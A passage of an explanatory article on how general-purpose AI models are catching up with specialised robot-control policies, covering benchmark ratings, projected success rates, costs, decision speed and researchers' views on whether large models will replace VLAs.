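GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2051, and π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, has about 1250. The 800-point difference gives Astra odds of about 100 to 1 against π0. The leader's odds against π0 doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

Such odds only show how policies compare with each other. A policy that completed 12% of tasks on every benchmark would have enormous odds against one that completed 10%, because it would always outscore it. Playground also measures performance more directly, by tracking the share of tasks on which the leading policy succeeds in at least four out of five attempts. On five benchmarks followed since January 2025, this share grew from 25% to 43% within three months, after taking the whole previous year to rise from 17% to 25%. The acceleration is therefore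 real, though less dramatic by this measure.

The recent pace also depends on very few models. The leader's odds rose a little more than ninefold in three months, or roughly 380 points. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 of those points within eight days. Specialised robot models have stayed on the slower two-year trend.

Playground projects that if the pace of improvement since September lasted another year, the best model would finish about nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, at about three minutes and $12 each. The lower price comes entirely from failing less often. With one success in ten attempts, $115 per completed task works out to about $11.50 per attempt, so with nine successes in ten, each success would cost about $13. The projection does not require cheaper or faster models, but it assumes that two exceptional weeks in November are typical of the coming year.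 At the slower pace, the best model would finish only about a quarter of the tasks.

It is unclear why the two models improved. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding ability would predict, judging by earlier models. Playground believes that the laboratories now train their models specifically for robots, but says that public results can't confirm this. If Playground is right, the newest models are less purely general than GPT-6 Astra, and their success is partly evidence for the value of robot-specific training.

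### Will they replace specialised models?

Researchers and company founders disagree about how far general-purpose models can go in controlling robots. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one large model to do both the reasoning and the movement. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, predicted that GPT-7 might solve the problem outright in 2027, according to 虎嗅网. Unitree is best known for its robot bodies, so better models from anyone would help it. In the same article, a co-founder of a world-model company gives such companies a window of one to two years.

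The strongest argument for replacing VLAs with general-purpose language models is generalisation. VLAs need demonstrations for most new tasks and careful conversion for each new arm, while GPT-6 Astra controlled eight different robots from written descriptions. Xu Huazhe of Tsinghua University describes a test in which the model had to put a flower with a split stem into a vase. It first pinched the two halves together, though no one had shown it how. A policy trained on intact stems would not have learned to do this. The main objection is that general knowledge does not supply fine movements. This held for the puzzle piece in September, but the results with the tongs and the T-shirt have since weakened the objection.

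The objection about speed is harder to answer. Zeyu Shen of Princeton told Williams that GPT-6 Astra was too slow and reacted too little to sudden changes to take over everything. 虎嗅网 quotes the founder of another robotics company, Chen Boyuan, who found that the model needed 40 minutes to an hour to pick up a cup. Xu adds that it spends about as long thinking about an easy movement as about a hard one. GPT-6.2 Astra takes 10.1 seconds per decision, about 100 times as long as π0.5. If the delay kept falling by a third every two months, as it did between the two Ember-0 tests, closing that gap would take nearly two years. This forecast rests on only two measurements, but they show that the gap can narrow.

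The price per task may be less of an obstacle than the time. In the LIBERO-PRO tests, putting one item in a basket used about 0.28 million tokens, or 28 cents, and took 18 minutes. For the robot in the previous section that picks up a part every 30 seconds, 28 cents a pick would come to about $270 a shift. A factory might pay that, but at 18 minutes a pick it would need 36 robots to match the output of that one. Harder tasks cost far more. In an Nvidia test cited by Huxiu (虎嗅网), having GPT-6 Astra review a VLA's movements cost $17.72 per attempt.

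Specialised models have their clearest advantage when the model must run on the robot itself. GPT-6 Astra is far too large for a robot's own computer, so Shen expects robots to need a small local model in case the connection fails. The large model could still make most of the decisions while a smaller policy handles quick movements, as in the slow and fast pairs described earlier. Some of the dispute is about how much work will be left for the smaller model.

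In a poll of more than 100 researchers at a major robotics conference in autumn 2026, about a third said that robotics research was over, but the largest group regarded the large models as tools, 虎嗅网 reports. Using a large model to train a separate control policy avoids the problems of speed and size. A student at the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo gave GPT-6 Astra a single instruction, and the model worked in a simulator for a day and a half until it had trained a policy to spin a pen in a robot hand. That policy can then control the hand without the large model.
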